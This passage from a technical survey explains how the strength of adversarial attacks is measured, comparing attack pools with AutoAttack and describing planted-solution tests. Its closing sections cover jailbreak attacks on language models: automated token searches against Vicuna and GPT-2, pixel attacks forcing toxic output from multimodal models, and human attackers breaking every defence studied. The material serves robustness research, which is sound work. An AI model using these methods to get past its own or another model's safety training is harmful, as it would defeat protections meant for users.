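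Running the whole pool takes many queries, so they also select smaller combinations. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the average index most per extra query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. The average index for the 17 defences used in the selection differed from that for the 13 held out by less than 0.4 percentage points at every limit and for every norm.

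The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out defences. The average indices for AutoAttack are calculated from the individual scores.

| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's average index | 97.83% | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Combination's average index | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Defences where the combination's index is at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
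| Defences where it does at least as well at the standard radius | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy it leaves, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The comparison by index favours the combinations. Scionis and colleagues built the frontier from their own pool, which doesn't include AutoAttack, so each combination is measured against a longer run of its own attacks. If AutoAttack finds a nearer example than the whole pool does, the frontier doesn't change. They also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between points at ten radii. Where the true curve flattens out, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look slightly weaker.

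Robust accuracy at the standard radius is a fairer comparison, because it doesn't depend on the frontier. Both results are upper bounds on the true value, so the lower one is closer to it. By this measure the combinations are better under L2 and AutoAttack is slightly better under L∞, so neither can safely replace the exact answer. On one ImageNet defence under L2, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the combination gave 15.5%, so AutoAttack overstated the robustness by at least 4.8 points. On another ImageNet defence under L∞, AutoAttack gave 32.2% and the combination gave 33.1%, so out of 1,000 test images, AutoAttack succeeded on at least nine where the combination failed.

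Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence has a lower curve after 4,000 queries than an established defence has after the full 12,000, they would reject the new one immediately, because more queries can only lower its curve further. This correctly predicts that the new defence would do worse on the full test, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust. A stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve too, perhaps by more.

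They acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and can't fairly evaluate defences that hide gradients. This is a serious gap, because attacks have most often failed together on such defences. The best evidence that pools are accurate is still Marro and Lombardi's comparison on small networks, where their seven attacks came within 2% to 4% of the exact average distance.

### A planted solution

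Comparing a pool of attacks can show that one is weak only if another does better. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack without needing a stronger one. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example must exist near each test image, then run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack can't find an example there, its failure on the original network is not evidence of robustness.

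They keep every layer except the last. For a test image and a radius ε, they draw random images well inside the ball of radius ε around the test image and a few on its surface, and record what the remaining layers compute for each. They then train a new last layer to give the inner images one label and the surface images another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each surface image is an adversarial example at distance ε. If it doesn't, they skip that test image. They also scale the new layer's output to the range of the original scores, because some attacks fail when scores are very large or very small.

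The attack's test score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They also try random sampling with about as many queries as the attack uses. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

For example, take the two-ReLU network at the input 0.5 with a radius of 0.25, and let the inner points lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the test plants one example at 0.25. The second ReLU's output is 0.2 there and at most 0.05 at the inner points, so a new last layer can switch labels where that output passes 0.125. This makes every input from 0.25 up to 0.325 adversarial. But the second ReLU is off at 0.5, so the new margin is flat there and a downhill search can't start. The attack correctly fails the test, since it also misses the real adversarial examples between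 0.25 and 0.3.

If the test plants its example at 0.75, the new layer uses the first ReLU, which is on at 0.5, and the search finds the example easily. If the test chose a side at random, the attack would score about 0.5 over many trials, still far below 0.95. But if the test plants both examples, the search can always move right, and this weak attack passes. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that planting more examples makes the test easier.

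They applied the test to published evaluations of 13 defences, all of which later attacks had broken or their own attacks went on to break. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. Nine of those eleven defences had been broken before, and the test led to new attacks on the other two:

| Defence | Test score of the original attack | Score of the new attack | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
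| Sarkar and colleagues | 0.04 | 1.0 | 60.15% → at most 1% |
| Yang and colleagues, with a detector | 0.26 and 0.63 | 0.99 | 99% → below 12% |

In the first evaluation, a setting that should have stayed fixed changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Correcting it and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 broke the defence.

The second defence has a detector that rejects suspicious images, and the original attack ignored it. Such defences need two tests. In one, the attack must find a misclassified image that the detector accepts, and in the other, a misclassified image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass either test by luck, but is unlikely to pass both.

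Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test couldn't detect this because its modified classifier always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

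Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences they targeted. A low score therefore means that an attack may miss adversarial examples, not that it is useless. Zimmermann and colleagues take such scores as a hint that even stronger attacks exist.

On one defence, the attacks' test scores could be compared with their actual strength. FAB was the strongest, leaving the defence with a robust accuracy of 0.71%, compared with 8.16% for APGD and 32.32% for the original PGD attack. Moving the modified classifier's decision boundary closer to the planted examples gave attacks less room to succeed. The test scores of PGD and APGD then fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

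The user must choose the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time. This gives the user considerable freedom to let a favoured attack pass. Comparison with random sampling is the only safeguard against this, so a result without it is hard to interpret.

Even a well-chosen test measures the attack on a different classifier. The real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones, as they are when the planted example in the two-ReLU test is on the right. A new last layer can also remove the feature that made the attack fail. The defence that pairs each real label with a dummy label would probably lose its dummy labels this way, and AutoAttack could then pass the test despite being weak against the original defence. Zimmermann and colleagues say that defences with an unusual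 last layer need their own version of the test.

The method doesn't measure overshoot either, because nobody knows the distance to the modified network's nearest adversarial example. The planted example lies at distance ε, but there are usually nearer ones. The test estimates how often an attack misses examples that exist, which is enough to reject a bad evaluation. SoundnessBench applies the same logic with hidden counterexamples, but it tests verifiers, and its counterexamples had to be hard for attacks to find.

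### Known solutions for language models

Language models raise the same problem. They read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so an attack can't change text by small amounts the way it changes pixels. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%, which could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

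The study followed Zimmermann's approach and built cases with a known solution. It used GPT-2, a small and older language model, and texts that the model nearly always continues in the same way, such as "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". The study put up to a million different token sequences in front of each text, recorded which token the model produced next, and chose a rare continuation as the target. Since this brute-force search had already found a sequence that produces the target, a strong enough attack would be able to find one too. The targets were harmless because the study was measuring the attacks' ability to search.

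The study gave the attacks the same number of tokens as the known solution, and then two, five and ten times as many.

| Tokens allowed | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Both attacks missed most of the solutions even with ten times the length, so their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. Results with images also cast doubt on its robustness. In the study's tests on models that accept pictures as well as text, including one built on Vicuna, PGD on the pixels produced the chosen toxic output every time. This doesn't prove that a text attack could have done so, but it shows that the safety training hadn't made the output impossible.

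Unlike a complete verifier, the brute-force search can't prove that no solution exists. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens, and a million samples cover a tiny fraction of them. The test therefore gives a miss rate only on cases where the search found a solution, and can't certify that any other case is safe.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why a fuller reference is hard to build for language models. A radius makes sense for images because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog wouldn't count as an attack. But a language model should refuse to produce harmful text whatever the prompt, so there is no natural starting point from which to measure a distance, and d* has no obvious equivalent. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack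 succeeded, and that judge can be wrong or be fooled itself. Human experts also often find better attacks than automated searches do.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that none of the 12 defences it evaluated withstood strong attacks designed for it. In the scenarios given to human attackers, people succeeded every time, while a fixed set of attack prompts never did. A human success can serve as a reference because it shows that a working attack exists, so an automated attack that fails on the same scenario has missed one. This reference is available only where people have succeeded, since their failure would not show that no attack exists.

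Later work has added other kinds of reference. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) states that language models still have no equivalent of AutoAttack and offers a trained attacker as a step towards one. *JailBound* (2026) defines the worst case as the most effective attack in a finite set of candidates. This is another pool reference, so, like AttackBench, it misses any stronger attack outside the pool.

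*JailMeter* (2026) uses people's labels of whether a model's answers really fulfilled a harmful request as its reference. The judgments of the program it introduces match those labels in 97.27% of cases. This helps identify attacks that only appear to succeed, but not cases where an attack fails to find an input that would have worked.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) comes closest to a verifier's question by asking whether a model can give a harmful response to a particular prompt with more than a certain probability. Exhaustive search could answer this in theory. In practice, finding such a response proves that one exists, but an unsuccessful search doesn't guarantee that none does. The search also covers only one prompt, so even a complete answer wouldn't show how the model could respond to a different one.

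Evaluations of current language models therefore still seem to lack an exact reference, and the GPT-2 cases remain the closest substitute. An exact answer is possible if the permitted change is small enough. If an attacker may replace only one given token, testing every replacement takes about 50,000 runs of GPT-2 and can prove that none works. Testing every replacement for two given tokens would take about 2.5 billion runs, and real attackers can write the whole prompt.
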